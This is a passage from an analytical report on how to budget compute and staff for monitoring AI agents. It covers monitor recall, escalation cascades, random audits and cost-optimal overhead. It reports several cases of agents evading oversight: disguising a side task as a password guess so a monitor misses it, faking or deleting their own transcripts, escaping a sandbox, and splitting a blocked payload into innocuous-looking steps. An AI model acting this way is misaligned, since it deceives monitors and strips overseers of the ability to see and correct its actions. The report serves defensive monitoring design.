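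More reasoning doesn't always help. In one of METR's runs, the agent's side task was to write a certain phrase into a notes file. It disguised the phrase as a password guess, searched the file to check that it was there, and then added it again. METR thinks a person would have found this suspicious, but GPT-5, the monitor, missed it at both medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, it put the probability of a side task at 3%, below the 12% needed for a flag.

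### Making the agent easier to monitor

Deployers can also spend compute on the agent instead of the monitor. OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and giving the monitor the reasoning they produced in response. This improved detection, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time, and asking repeatedly improved it further. Showing the monitor only the model's reply helped less. The models tended not to admit things in their replies but revealed more in their reasoning.

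If the provider still has the session in its cache, a follow-up question would cost about 5 cents with Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than 2% of the price of the session. That covers rereading the 210,000 tokens at the cached price and writing 1,000 more. The deployer can also ask the question only in suspicious sessions. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

A more compute-intensive option is to change the model used as the agent. OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra inference compute and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Companies' usual figures for monitoring overhead would not include the extra compute, because the agent uses it. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend, so the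 size of the tax is uncertain.

### Repeated looks

Another way to spend is to have monitors check the same session several times and flag it if any of them finds something. If each look catches a share r of harmful sessions, and the errors are independent, then k looks catch:

1 − (1 − r)^k

With a recall of 60% per look, two independent looks catch 84% of harmful sessions and three catch 94%. But if every look misses the best-disguised quarter of harmful sessions and catches 80% of the rest, the first look still catches 60% overall, while further looks can never bring the total above 75%.

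| Looks | Independent errors | A quarter of sessions fool every look | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 60% |

In the middle column, the second look adds 12 points, the third adds about 2, and the fourth and fifth together add less than 1. Five looks use five times as much compute as one.

METR found a case like those in the middle column. An agent built on OpenAI's o3-pro had to copy a phrase into a file while trying to get a password out of a small model. It first sent the phrase to the small model as a guess, then noted it in the file as a "candidate password". Every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score, and some described it as reasonable debugging. Rerunning any of those monitors would probably not have changed the result. METR thinks such skilful disguises are rare in its data, but a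 deliberate attacker would use them more often.

Repeated looks also add false alarms. To keep the overall false positive rate the same, the deployer has to raise the threshold for each look, which partly reduces the recall gained.

A deployer can test whether a second check is worth adding by running the first and second checks on the same set of known bad cases. If each catches 60% and together they catch about 84%, their errors are close to independent. If together they catch 62%, the second check adds almost nothing. A probe and a text reviewer are more likely to make independent errors than two runs of the same model with the same prompt.

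### When the reasoning becomes less readable

Most of the gains from stronger monitors and longer reasoning depend on the transcript being accurate and complete. A stronger text monitor can notice signs of tampering, but it can't read what the agent has removed. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. Henry reports that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it small-scale, and that METR could not rule out having missed better attempts.

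Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's earlier research found that monitoring this reasoning can "cause a model to hide its intent". This can happen when developers penalize a model for writing down bad intentions, because it may stop writing them down but still misbehave. Larger models may also do more of their thinking internally and less in writing.

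So far, there is limited evidence that monitorability is declining. OpenAI tracked it through two of its large reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) and found that it rose early on and then changed little, but two runs can't show what would happen in much larger ones. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents this struggle as reassuring because a model that can't easily control its reasoning will find it harder to fool a monitor that reads it. In 2026, OpenAI released data and code from its monitorability tests and added results to the published safety reports for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Deployers can use such results to check whether a new model is harder to monitor before they rely on an old recall figure.

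### Tests built from known incidents

A test on recorded incidents includes only the incidents that somebody found. Suppose 200 harmful sessions occurred and the company found 100 of them. A monitor that catches 80 of those has a measured recall of 80%. The other 100 were probably harder to notice, and if the monitor catches only 20 of them, its true recall is 50%. The error is worst when the same kind of monitor found the recorded incidents. Comparisons between monitors are less distorted than the absolute figures, but they can still mislead, because a stronger monitor may help most on the missing incidents.

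An AI company would have to inspect a random sample of sessions to learn what its monitors missed, because it has nothing like the chargebacks that reveal missed fraud. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, it would need to inspect a million to find about ten, and the inspection would have to be better than the monitor it was checking. At 44 cents to read a long session with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the audit would cost $440,000.

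Simulated attacks are cheaper, and their designers know the right answer for each one. OpenAI uses them alongside recorded incidents, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds adversarial auditing, which deliberately puts a model's behaviour under stress. But a simulated attack is limited by the skill of the person or model that wrote it. In METR's test, only a small minority of runs involved an interesting attempt to hide, and METR had not trained or prompted its agents to conceal their reasoning. Agents that tried harder would probably have escaped detection more often, lowering every monitor's recall.

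## How a monitoring budget is divided among cheap checks, expensive checks and people

### OpenAI's five layers

OpenAI monitors its research models with a cascade of five layers. Layers 0 to 3 are automated: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. People make up the final layer. Each automated layer uses more compute per case than the one before it.

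The probes score every token the model writes, so they can flag a concern during a session. The later layers examine the full sequence of activity. If the evidence suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the work.

Before running any probe, OpenAI uses a simple rule to determine which work it must monitor. In August 2026, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it concluded that a newer model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools.

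This rule takes almost no compute to apply, because OpenAI already knows which model is running and whether it has tools. It resembles the fixed rules that come first in a payment check. It is also crude, because it excludes weaker models with tools. Unless some other monitor covers those models, the five layers do not monitor what they do.

### What the 20% and 16% figures measure

OpenAI's monitoring overhead is roughly 20%, but it varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

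If the probes are anything like the one that adds 0.0007% to Gemma's compute, nearly all of the 20% must come from the later layers. If monitoring a session that reaches those layers takes, on average, as much compute as the session itself used, then one session in five must be reaching them. If it takes ten times as much, one in 50 would be enough to account for the 20%.

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reported that "safety reasoning" used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches of its public products. This figure has a different denominator, because total compute presumably includes the safety reasoning. Measured against the remaining 84%, safety reasoning would be about 19% (16 ÷ 84). That is close to the 20% figure, but the 16% was a peak for products with public users, while the 20% is a rough estimate for internal research.

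The 16% goes to Safety Reasoner, a language model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI often launches a product with strict policies and a lot of compute for applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks. A deployer that copied this approach would need its largest budget at launch, when it knows least about how people will use the product.

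For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the content related to the subject, and Safety Reasoner checks only that content. In some cases it runs after the user has received the answer, to avoid delaying it. For images and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which is the downloadable version of its Safety Reasoner. The reasoning model has the advantage when a harm is new or the policy keeps changing, because staff can rewrite a policy faster than they can collect examples and retrain a classifier. Once a deployer has enough labels, it can switch to a trained classifier for that harm and use the saved compute elsewhere.

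### Adding up the cost of a cascade

The cost of a cascade per session is:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + (share reaching stage 2 × cost of stage 2) + (share reaching stage 3 × cost of stage 3) + …

Each stage's share is a fraction of all traffic, not of the previous stage's traffic. The next table applies the formula to a cascade built like OpenAI's, for agent sessions that cost $3 each to run. All the numbers are invented, though the prices of the reviewer and the automated investigation are close to those in the earlier examples. The last row assumes that three people spend half an hour on each case at $100 an hour.

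| Stage | Share of sessions reaching it | Cost per case | Cost averaged over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 100% | $0.00003 | 0.003 cents |
| Model-based reviewer | 5% | $0.45 | 2.25 cents |
| Investigative agent | 0.1% | $15 | 1.5 cents |
| Automated investigation | 0.005% | $300 | 1.5 cents |
| People | 0.001% | $150 | 0.15 cents |
| Total | | | 5.4 cents |

The total is 1.8% of the cost of the sessions. An automated investigation costs 10 million times as much per case as the probes, but takes up little more than a quarter of the budget because only one session in 20,000 reaches it. If the investigative agent became worse at clearing innocent sessions and passed on one in 2,000, that row alone would rise to 15 cents, and the overhead would exceed 6% before counting the extra work for people. A deployer that wants to control its bill therefore has to track escalation rates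 at least as closely as model prices.

### An early miss is final

A cascade catches a harmful session only if every stage in turn finds it suspicious:

total recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 × recall of stage 3 × …

If four automated stages each caught 90% of what reached them, together they would catch 66%, and human reviewers who also recognized 90% would lower the total to 59%. If the probes catch 70%, even perfect reviewers can't raise the total above 70%.

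Each stage's recall in the formula is calculated only over the harmful sessions that reach that stage, so it may differ from the recall a deployer measures by testing each monitor separately. The harmful sessions that a probe flags for review are probably the more blatant ones, so a reviewer may have higher recall in the cascade than in a test on every kind of harm.

The first stage should therefore err on the side of sending too much to the next stage. The topic classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner work this way. It is much easier to tell whether a conversation is about biology than whether it is dangerous, so a small model can do it with few misses. But every harmless biology question then goes to Safety Reasoner, which is expensive to run.

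Together, the two formulas show where the next dollar does the most good. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, the probes escalate 5% of sessions and catch 80% of the harmful ones, and the later stages catch 75% of the harmful sessions they receive. In a million sessions, the cascade catches 60 of the 100 harmful ones. The deployer could lower the probes' threshold so that they escalate 10% of sessions and catch 90% of the harmful ones. The extra 50,000 reviews, at 45 cents each, would cost $22,500 and raise the total caught to 67 or 68, which works out to $3,000 for each extra catch. Or the deployer could keep the threshold and buy a reviewer that costs three times as much and raises the later stages' catch rate from 75% to 85%. This would cost an extra $45,000 for eight more catches, or about $5,600 each. The lower threshold is the better purchase here, but the more expensive reviewer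 would be better if the probes already caught 95% of harmful sessions.

Some early misses are found in other ways. Once staff confirm one bad session, they can pull every other session from the same account or agent. Employees may also notice something odd. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's March 2026 monitor for coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. But employees can only report what they see, and according to the same article, OpenAI couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed on real traffic.

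### Random samples of unflagged traffic

To find out what the probes miss, a deployer can send the reviewer a random sample of the sessions that they did not flag. Suppose the probes flag 5% of sessions and the deployer adds a random 5% of the rest:

5% + (5% × 95%) = 9.75%

The sample nearly doubles the reviewer's load. With a million sessions a day, it adds 47,500 reviews, which cost about $21,000 at 45 cents each.

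Sampling is an inefficient way to catch harm. If the probes miss 20 harmful sessions a day, a 5% sample contains one of them on average. For about the same budget, lowering the threshold in the earlier example sent ten more harmful sessions to the reviewer.

Paying a reviewer to read randomly chosen unflagged sessions lets the deployer estimate what share of unflagged sessions is harmful. If that share is q, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions are all harmless is (1 − q)^n, which is 5% when q is about 3/n. So if the reviewer reads n sessions and finds none harmful, the deployer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of unflagged sessions are harmful. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

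If one day's sample of 47,500 sessions contains no harmful ones, the upper limit on the harmful share is 3 ÷ 47,500, or about one session in 16,000. That still allows 60 harmful sessions a day among the 950,000 unflagged ones. If the probes caught 80 that day, their recall could be as low as 57%. After 30 days with no harmful sessions in the sample, the limit falls to two a day, and the probes' recall would be at least about 97%. A single day's sample is weak evidence because, in this example, it would contain no harmful sessions on more than a third of days even though the probes miss 20 every day.

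The limit covers only harm that the reviewer can recognize. If the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful sessions in the sample, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If harm is disguised so that both the probes and the reviewer miss it, a larger sample won't reveal it, so people should read some of the sample themselves.

The 5% figure is arbitrary, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of sessions in the sample and hardly at all on their share of the traffic. A 0.5% sample of 10 million daily sessions gives about the same precision as a 5% sample of one million. Showing that fewer than one unflagged session in 100,000 is harmful takes about 300,000 reviews that find no harm. These would cost $135,000 at 45 cents each, or about $500 for short chats that a cheaper model can read for 0.17 cents each. The deployer can also take more of the sample from sessions that scored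 just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for this, as Manapat recommends for payments.

Random sampling also makes it harder to exploit a known blind spot. If an attacker has found a way past the probes, each session still has a 5% chance of review. Over 50 sessions, the reviewer has a 92% chance of reading at least one.

OpenAI also audits current internal traffic to evaluate its monitoring. These audits use the agents' real work, which may include kinds of misbehaviour that no test designer thought of.

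### Which cases to escalate

When the reviewer can read only a fixed share of sessions, the deployer has to choose them. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, gives the best choice. For each possible result from the cheap monitors, the deployer calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = how common the result is among harmful sessions ÷ how common it is among harmless ones

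It then escalates sessions in order from the highest ratio to the lowest until the budget runs out. Here is an invented example with two probes, A and B.

| Probes that fire | Share of harmful sessions | Share of harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Only A | 25% | 1% | 25 |
| Only B | 15% | 3% | 5 |
| Neither | 20% | 95.5% | 0.2 |

Suppose the reviewer can read 2% of sessions. Harmful sessions are so rare that they take up almost none of this. The sessions in the top two rows take up 1.5%, and the deployer fills the remaining 0.5% with a random sixth of the "only B" sessions. The reviewer then sees 40% + 25% + 2.5% = 67.5% of harmful sessions. Escalating every session where B fires would send the reviewer 3.5% of all sessions but only 55% of the harmful ones.

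No other way of using the 2% gives higher recall. Suppose a deployer skips some "only A" sessions that make up 0.1% of harmless traffic and reads the same number of "only B" sessions instead. The skipped sessions have a ratio of 25, so they contain 2.5% of all harmful sessions, while the sessions read in their place have a ratio of 5 and contain 0.5%. Reversing the swap raises recall by two percentage points without increasing the number of sessions read. The deployer can keep making swaps like this until its choices match the ranking. *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua et al., 2025) applies the lemma to AI agents, looking for the best combination of monitors under a limit on average cost.

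The lemma treats every harmful session as equally bad. To take account of the stakes, the deployer can rank by expected loss. When harm is rare, this is roughly:

expected loss = base rate × likelihood ratio × possible damage

Suppose an agent could do $1,000 of damage in one session, where it edits test files, and $1 million in another, where it can write to a customer database. The probes give the first session a likelihood ratio of 50 and the second a ratio of 5. If the base rate is one in 10,000 for both, the expected losses are $5 and $500. The reviewer should read the database session first, although the evidence against it is ten times weaker. If some sessions take longer to read, the deployer should also divide each expected loss by the cost of the review.

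The likelihood ratios, like the possible damage, are partly guesses. A deployer has millions of harmless sessions, so it can measure very accurately how often a result occurs among them, but for harmful sessions it may have only a few dozen incidents and some simulated attacks. A session with a kind of harm that appears in neither could get a low ratio and never reach the reviewer, which is another reason to keep some of the budget for random samples.

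### How many people it takes

Anthropic's deployed classifiers flag 0.05% of traffic and refuse those requests automatically, so nobody has to read each one. If a deployer with 10 million exchanges a day had the same flag rate and wanted a person to check every flag, it would have 5,000 to review each day. At five minutes each, that would take 417 hours, or 52 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break. To cover every day of the year with reviewers who each work 220 days, the deployer would have to employ about 86.

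At $40 an hour, those reviewers cost about $16,700 a day. At the price given earlier of 0.17 cents per exchange, Kimi K2 0905 could read all 10 million exchanges for $17,000. So a deployer would pay about as much for people to read one exchange in 2,000 as for a language model to read every one.

Having the same model read just the 5,000 flags would cost $8.50. If it cleared 80% of them, the remaining 1,000 would need about 10 reviewers instead of 52. It would also clear some real cases by mistake, ten a day if 100 of the flags were real and it recognized 90 of them. The deployer could use some of the 42 reviewers' wages it saved to have a few people recheck a sample of what the model cleared.

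OpenAI's March 2026 system needed far fewer people. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or about seven a day. If "tens of millions" of sessions means 30 million, the alert rate was one in 30,000, a fifteenth of the rate in the example above. Even if each alert took two hours to investigate, two people could keep up on an average day. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so fewer were unplanned.

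The two rates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's count excludes alerts below moderate severity and OpenAI's employees are less likely than the public to attack the system. But the monitor probably also explains part of the gap. OpenAI built it on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a capable reasoning model, and gave it each agent's full history, including its reasoning. Such a monitor uses much more compute per session than a small classifier, and it can clear many cases that a classifier would leave for people.

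Strong models can still raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, which is cheating to score well on a task, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Two in five alerts were therefore real, which is a good rate by the standards of most fraud teams. But the rate depends on how common the cheating was. If it had been a hundred times rarer, the same auditors would have produced about 20 real catches and at least 3,000 false alarms.

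People also have to check investigations done by AI. Hall and Thompson describe how METR's staff finished their work on the Hugging Face break-in with some doubts about whether their AI investigators' account was accurate. An automated investigation saves time only if a person can quickly check the evidence behind its summary, however confident the summary sounds.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

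The people at the end of OpenAI's cascade have 30 minutes to handle each critical alert, so the average number of alerts is a poor guide to how many staff OpenAI needs. Suppose critical alerts arrive at random, one an hour on average, and a team takes the full 30 minutes over each. The team is busy only half the time on average, but there is a 39% chance that another alert arrives while it is working on one, so it will miss deadlines unless a second team is on call. At one alert every six hours, the chance is 8%.

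Real alerts also tend to arrive in clusters. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and a monitor that paged staff separately about each one would have overwhelmed them within minutes. Grouping related alerts into one incident would make much better use of the responders' half hour.

Under OpenAI's rule, staff should pause any activity they can't clear in time, so a shortage of staff leads to more interrupted research rather than more missed incidents. This is safer than the practice at payment firms, where a shortage of analysts leads the firm to raise its threshold and let some suspicious orders through without review. But the rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, since a pause can leave a large training run idle, and staff may feel pressure to clear alerts they haven't fully understood.

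Stopping a model takes much less time than deciding to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, connected to every research inference workload, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system goes down. But the alert and the staff's decision can each take 30 minutes, so an agent could keep working for an hour before the 35 seconds begin. Speeding up the stop would save at most 35 seconds, while a faster investigator, or an automatic pause while people look at the case, could save many minutes.

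In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for long-running models that pauses the session and asks the user to review it. The user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This spreads the first review across everyone who uses the system and gives the decision to the person who knows what they asked the model to do. Card issuers do much the same when they ask a cardholder to confirm a payment. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

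A user who is busy, or who has seen ten false alarms that week, may approve the next request without reading it. Asking the user also offers no protection when the user is the one trying to cause harm, so a deployer still needs its own reviewers to handle misuse.

### Spending heavily on the riskiest actions

A deployer could also reserve its most expensive checks for the few actions that could do the most damage, such as changes to a production database or to the code that trains the next model. Spending 100 times the usual compute on one action in 1,000 adds about 10% to the total:

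0.1% × (100 − 1) = 9.9%

With that budget for each critical action, a deployer could run several different monitors, conduct a long investigation, or use a slower agent that is easier to check. Spreading the same 10% evenly over all actions would allow little more than a light review of each.

The calculation assumes that the deployer knows which actions are critical. If the deployer has to use a classifier to find them, the classifier's mistakes can ruin the budget. The next table assumes the classifier recognizes 90% of critical actions.

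| False positive rate of the classifier | Actions that get the expensive treatment | Added compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.09% | 108% |

Here, a 1% false positive rate more than doubles the deployer's total compute, though it would be respectable for most monitors. In every row, one critical action in ten gets only the ordinary checks.

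Permissions are a better way to recognize many critical actions. An agent needs particular credentials to write to a production database, so the deployer can trigger the expensive checks whenever an agent uses them. This trigger needs no model and produces almost no errors. Companies already limit how many employees can move money from their bank accounts, and they can design their systems so that dangerous actions by AI agents also pass through a few controlled points. OpenAI's coverage rule applies the same idea on a larger scale by concentrating on capable models with tools. If the covered work made up a quarter of the company's inference compute, a 20% overhead on that work would be 5% overall.

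Limiting a model's permissions doesn't help when it gives a dangerous answer to a question about pathogens, because the text itself is harmful. The deployer has to rely on something like OpenAI's topic classifiers instead, and the more compute-intensive check has to use little enough compute to run on many harmless questions.

An agent may also avoid the points where controls apply. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a coding agent that got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent tried to obscure suspicious content and split the work of building a payload into small steps so that no single step looked like a problem. It then switched to an approach that respected the restriction. A system that judged each action separately might have rated every step as routine. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also began by escaping their sandbox.

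For this reason, a deployer that spends heavily on critical actions still needs a monitor that reads whole sessions everywhere else. In the invented cascade above, that monitor cost less than 2%, and adding the expensive treatment for one action in 1,000 would bring the total to about 12%.

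## How large the total monitoring budget should be

The standard economic rule is that a deployer should keep spending on monitoring until one more dollar prevents just one dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the damage incidents would do, multiplied by their probability. It should include harm to outsiders, though a deployer has less incentive to count it.

The cost of monitoring includes the false alarms it causes. Suppose another $1,000 of monitoring would prevent $1,500 of expected harm, but its false alarms would cost $700 in reviewers' time and customers' goodwill. The full cost would be $1,700, so the deployer should not spend the money.

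### A formula for the best overhead

Let C be the cost of the monitored compute, H the expected harm without monitoring over the same period, and m the monitoring overhead. A simple curve with diminishing returns is:

recall = R × (1 − e^(−km))

R is the highest recall that any budget can reach, and k determines how quickly extra spending gets there. The curve assumes that the deployer puts each dollar where it catches the most. If every missed case does the same average damage, then:

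total cost = mC + H × (1 − recall)

An extra dollar of monitoring stops paying for itself when kRH × e^(−km) has fallen to C. Solving for m gives:

best m = (1/k) × ln(kRH ÷ C)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If kRH is below C, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm, and the best m is zero.

For example, if k = 20 and R = 0.9, the first 3.5% of overhead gives half the maximum recall, and each further 3.5% halves the remaining gap. The table shows a deployer with $1 million of compute and $1 million of expected harm.

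| Overhead | Recall | Monitoring cost | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5% | 57% | $50,000 | $431,000 | $481,000 |
| 10% | 78% | $100,000 | $222,000 | $322,000 |
| 14.4% | 85% | $144,000 | $150,000 | $294,000 |
| 20% | 88% | $200,000 | $116,000 | $316,000 |
| 30% | 90% | $300,000 | $102,000 | $402,000 |

The total is lowest at an overhead of 14.4%, but it stays within about 10% of its minimum for any overhead between 10% and 20%, so a deployer gains little by working out the overhead to a decimal place.

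Monitoring is worthwhile only when expected harm, H, is above 5.6% of C. Above that threshold, each tenfold rise in H adds 11.5 percentage points (ln 10 ÷ 20) to the best overhead, which is about 3% when H is 10% of C and about 26% when H is ten times C.

The formula can also include false alarms. If every dollar of monitoring compute causes another dollar of false-alarm costs, monitoring costs twice as much, so 2C replaces C in the formula. This lowers the best overhead by 3.5 points, from 14.4% to 11%, when H equals C, and reduces it to zero when H is 10% of C. The same adjustment applies if the compute could have earned twice its cost by serving customers.

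The value of k matters at least as much as the amount of harm.

| k | Overhead for half the maximum recall | Best m if H is 10% of C | Best m if H equals C | Best m if H is 10 times C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 0% | 30% | 76% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 500 | 0.14% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cut the overhead of Anthropic's weapons classifiers from 23.7% to about 1% without making them noticeably easier to break, which in effect raised k more than twentyfold. A deployer with a monitor this efficient can spend very little and still get close to the monitor's maximum recall.

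### A chatbot, a coding agent and a frontier model

The next table applies k = 20 and R = 0.9 to three invented deployers.

| Deployment | Monthly compute | Expected monthly harm | Best overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions about a shop | $5,000 | $200 | 0% |
| Coding agent that can change production systems | $100,000 | $100,000 | 14% |
| Frontier model used inside the company that built it | $50 million | $500 million | 26% |

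The chatbot's harms are small, such as a promised refund that the shop has to honour. They cost $200 a month, or 4% of the shop's compute spending, which is too little to justify a dedicated monitor. The shop can still use fixed rules, which cost almost nothing, and whatever safeguards its AI supplier already runs.

For the coding agent, the harm figure assumes a 1 in 50 chance each month of a $5 million outage. A company could defend that guess with data on its own past outages. For the frontier model, the figure assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a $500 billion catastrophe, and no company has a record from which to estimate that.

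With the same k and R, OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20% would be optimal if expected harm were about three times the cost of the monitored compute. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the cost of its classifiers at close to 5% of inference in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which would be optimal if expected harm were 15% of the compute cost. Anthropic's figure of about 1% for its 2026 classifiers would imply 7%. This doesn't show that Anthropic expects so little harm from weapons misuse, because with k = 500, an overhead of about 1% is close to the best choice whether expected harm is a tenth of the compute cost or equal to it. Readers can therefore infer little about how much harm a company expects from its reported overhead unless the company also publishes how its detection improves with spending.

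The only public dollar figure for the cost of an AI incident is secondhand. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes of data, after warning more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Ninety days of this would cost $45 million. If the frontier deployer in the table had one such investigation a year, it would add $3.75 million a month to expected harm, or 7.5% of the compute. On its own, that justifies an overhead of only 1.5%. The figure leaves out paused research, lawsuits and damage to the organisations affected, but even a cost several times higher would not justify an overhead of 26%. In this model, only much worse events could justify a very large monitoring budget.

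### The Gordon–Loeb model and its 37% bound

Computer security has a well-known version of the same calculation. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm adds no further protection, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximize:

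[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

At the best z, another dollar of security reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That is the marginal rule again, and what made the paper famous is a bound that follows from it. For two families of curves, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. (The number e is about 2.718.)

The first family is S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive security spending is. With a potential loss of $400,000, α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the firm should spend $100,000 if every attempt would succeed, which is 25% of the expected loss. If half would succeed, it should spend $41,421, or about 21% of the $200,000 it expects to lose. If a quarter would succeed, it should spend nothing, even though it expects to lose $100,000, because the first dollar of security would save no more than a dollar.

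In the second family, S = v^(αz + 1), very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same loss and α, spending pays only when v is between about 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm should consider how much a given amount of spending reduces the expected loss, not how large the loss is. For AI, monitoring may be a poor use of money against a frightening harm that monitors can barely detect, and the deployer should deal with that harm in some other way.

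The recall curve used above obeys a similar bound. Writing x for kRH ÷ C, the ratio of monitoring spending to expected harm is:

mC ÷ H = R × ln(x) ÷ x

Monitoring should never cost more than R/e of the expected harm, or 33% when R is 0.9, because ln(x) ÷ x has a maximum of 1/e, at x = e. With an overhead of 5%, the best budget reaches that share when H is about 15% of C. It falls to 14% when H equals C and to 2.6% when H is ten times C.

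*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the Gordon–Loeb result to controls on AI agents, including review capacity, automatic shut-offs and records of what agents did. Its rule is to spend no more than a third of the expected harm from the agents' actions. This limit is useful when little is at stake. For example, the shop in the earlier table, with $200 of expected harm a month, shouldn't pay $500 for a monitor. But if expected harm is ten times the cost of compute, the limit is 333% of that cost, while the best overhead in the worked example is 26%, so a deployer could stay within the limit and still waste a lot of money.

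### Curves that break the bound

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was the limit for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it was not. He started with a threat that a firm can eliminate completely for a finite price, b:

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k

Suppose the expected loss is $100, b is also $100 and Willemson's exponent k (unrelated to the k in the recall curve) is 2. Spending $50 cuts the expected loss to $25, and the next dollar would save no more than a dollar, so the best budget is 50% of the original expected loss. Willemson proved that curves meeting all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions can justify spending as close to 50% as one likes. By relaxing one condition on the curve's smoothness, he found curves that justify spending almost 100%.

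Spending nearly as much as the expected loss makes sense if each dollar removes about the same amount of risk until none is left. A firm facing a $100 expected loss should then pay $95 to eliminate it, because each dollar prevents about $1.05 of expected loss. Monitoring rarely works like this, since its returns diminish and some harm always gets through. Disconnecting an agent from the internet can come closer, at least for harms that require a connection.

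Fixed costs can also push the optimal budget above the bound. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has basic security and can add to it in small amounts. A deployer building its first monitor has to collect examples, train the monitor and test it with attacks before it protects anything. Adding a fixed cost to Gordon and Loeb's model raises the amount the firm should spend by that full cost, unless the cost is so large that the firm should spend nothing.

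Returns can also increase at first. In OpenAI's test on recorded incidents, the weakest monitor caught about 20% and the middle one 63%, so a budget that covers only a weak monitor may prevent very little harm. Suppose a $10,000 monitoring budget prevents $5,000 of harm and a $30,000 budget prevents $60,000. A deployer applying the marginal rule from zero would spend nothing and miss a net gain of $30,000. The marginal rule finds the best budget only if returns diminish throughout. Otherwise, the deployer has to compare the total cost at several budgets, including zero.

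Gordon and Loeb's later *Investing in Cybersecurity* accepts that the 37% rule does not always hold, but notes that mathematicians have extended it to a wide range of curves. There is very little evidence on which curve describes real security spending. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2010) discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured the second family of curves. The study compared it only with the first, so some other curve might have fitted better.

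Willemson also asks how anyone can measure a loss that never occurs. For one half of the calculation, AI deployers have an advantage over firms buying physical security, because they can run monitors of different costs on the same recorded sessions and plot recall against spending. Harm that nobody has found will still be missing from the test. Replaying sessions also gives no estimate of H, for which the deployer first needs good records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an organisation that can't reconstruct what its agents did can't know what its controls are worth.

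### How far payments are a guide

Payment firms can estimate their equivalent of H much more easily. A card fraud costs roughly the amount of the payment, plus fees and any later frauds on the same card. Fraud happens often, the bank can usually refund the victim, and cardholders eventually report most cases.

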